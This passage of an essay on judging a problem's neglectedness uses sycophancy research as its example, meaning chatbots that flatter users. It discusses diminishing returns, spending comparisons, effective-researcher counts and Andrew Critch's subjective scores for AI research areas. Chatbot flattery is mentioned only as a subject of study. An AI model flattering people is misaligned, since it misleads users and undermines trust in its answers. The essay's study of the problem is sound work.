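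There are good reasons not to apply this to every small field. 80,000 Hours considers diminishing returns the norm, and thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. The first person on a problem may also find out whether it is solvable, which is valuable even if she makes no progress. Šimčikas agrees that this can outweigh the set-up costs. In Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern, returns also diminish in new fields, though more slowly. But he measured returns by the number of first-rate contributors, which is an uncertain guide to progress, and histories of established disciplines may leave out fields that never got past the first few people.

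Existing skills can reduce the work needed to start on a new problem. When a commenter suggested that animal charities could reuse their skills, Šimčikas replied that their corporate campaigns probably wouldn't work on bait sellers, but their experience lobbying legislators could help. Similarly, a psychologist who studies flattery can use an established method, the randomised experiment.

Ye and colleagues found 70 papers on sycophancy to review, so the field as a whole is past the stage of a lone pioneer. Complete teams that can also change a product seem much rarer, so increasing returns are more plausible for them. Cotton-Barratt notes that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in one part, so that progress on the other parts helps very little. If the hardest part of reducing sycophancy is persuading companies to release a less flattering chatbot, that part would remain neglected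 even if many researchers were measuring flattery.

### Money, past efforts and experts' scores

Counting money avoids some of the trouble with part-time staff and includes equipment and computing power, but the result depends on which spending is counted. Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, puts philanthropic spending at $6–10 billion a year for climate change and $1 billion for pandemic prevention, which makes pandemics look six to ten times as neglected. Spending from all sources is about $1.6 trillion for climate change and probably under $10 billion for reducing the chance of the worst pandemics, a ratio of at least 160. Most company spending on sycophancy is unpublished, so a total based on grants could be far too low.

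Economists sometimes combine money and people into an *effective number of researchers*, which the OECD describes as total research spending divided by the wage of a scientist. If a scientist earns $150,000, a $15 million programme has 100 effective researchers, even if it employs 40 people and spends the rest of its budget on computing and payments to participants. This measure adjusts for the quality of researchers only as far as their wages reflect it. 80,000 Hours believes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median, so two fields with equal budgets could still differ greatly in useful effort.

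Past results can replace a headcount. According to Todd, a campaign against caged eggs cost about $85 million over ten years and has spared around a billion chickens from cages, or about 12 per dollar. A donor considering a similar campaign can start from that figure without knowing how many people work on animal welfare. 80,000 Hours thinks this approach is sensible where such data exist, but very hard to use for original research or political advocacy.

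For research, Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating the effect of more resources from a field's past progress, assuming logarithmic returns. If medical research grew by 3% a year and added six months of healthy life per decade, each 3% increase in resources added about 0.6 months. A funder could make the same calculation for sycophancy research from yearly measurements of how much chatbots flatter people and how fast the research grew. The estimate would be misleading if flattery fell for some other reason, such as bad publicity.

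Experts can also judge neglect directly. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how neglected it was in 2015 and 2020, and predicted its score for 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

| Research area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-makers) | 9 | 8 | 7 |
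| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected every area to become less neglected, and his average neglectedness score falls from 6.5 to 4.6 to 2.8. Some of the reasons for his scores would not show up in a headcount. He thought robustness would never be neglected because companies need it to sell products, and he gave agent foundations a high score partly because about half of the world's progress on it came from one small institute.

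He listed the areas from the least to the most socially complex, and thought neglect roughly increased in that order. The scores support this only weakly. In 2020 the five more socially complex areas averaged 5.0 and the other five 4.2, but agent foundations, near the least socially complex end, had the highest score.

Such scores have no unit, so an 8 doesn't mean twice as neglected as a 4, and neither number can go into the three-factor formula. They also blur differences among the smallest fields. A later post that Dan Hendrycks co-wrote gives the maximum of three dots for neglectedness both to an area with "a handful of people" and to an area with nobody. These areas differ most if the first few people face set-up costs or need each other's skills.

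A broad category can contain a neglected problem even when many people work in the category. Preference learning, which includes the methods developers use to train chatbots on human ratings, had a neglectedness score of only 1 for 2020. Someone who filed sycophancy under that heading would have concluded that many people were working on it, even if hardly any were studying how flattery affects users.
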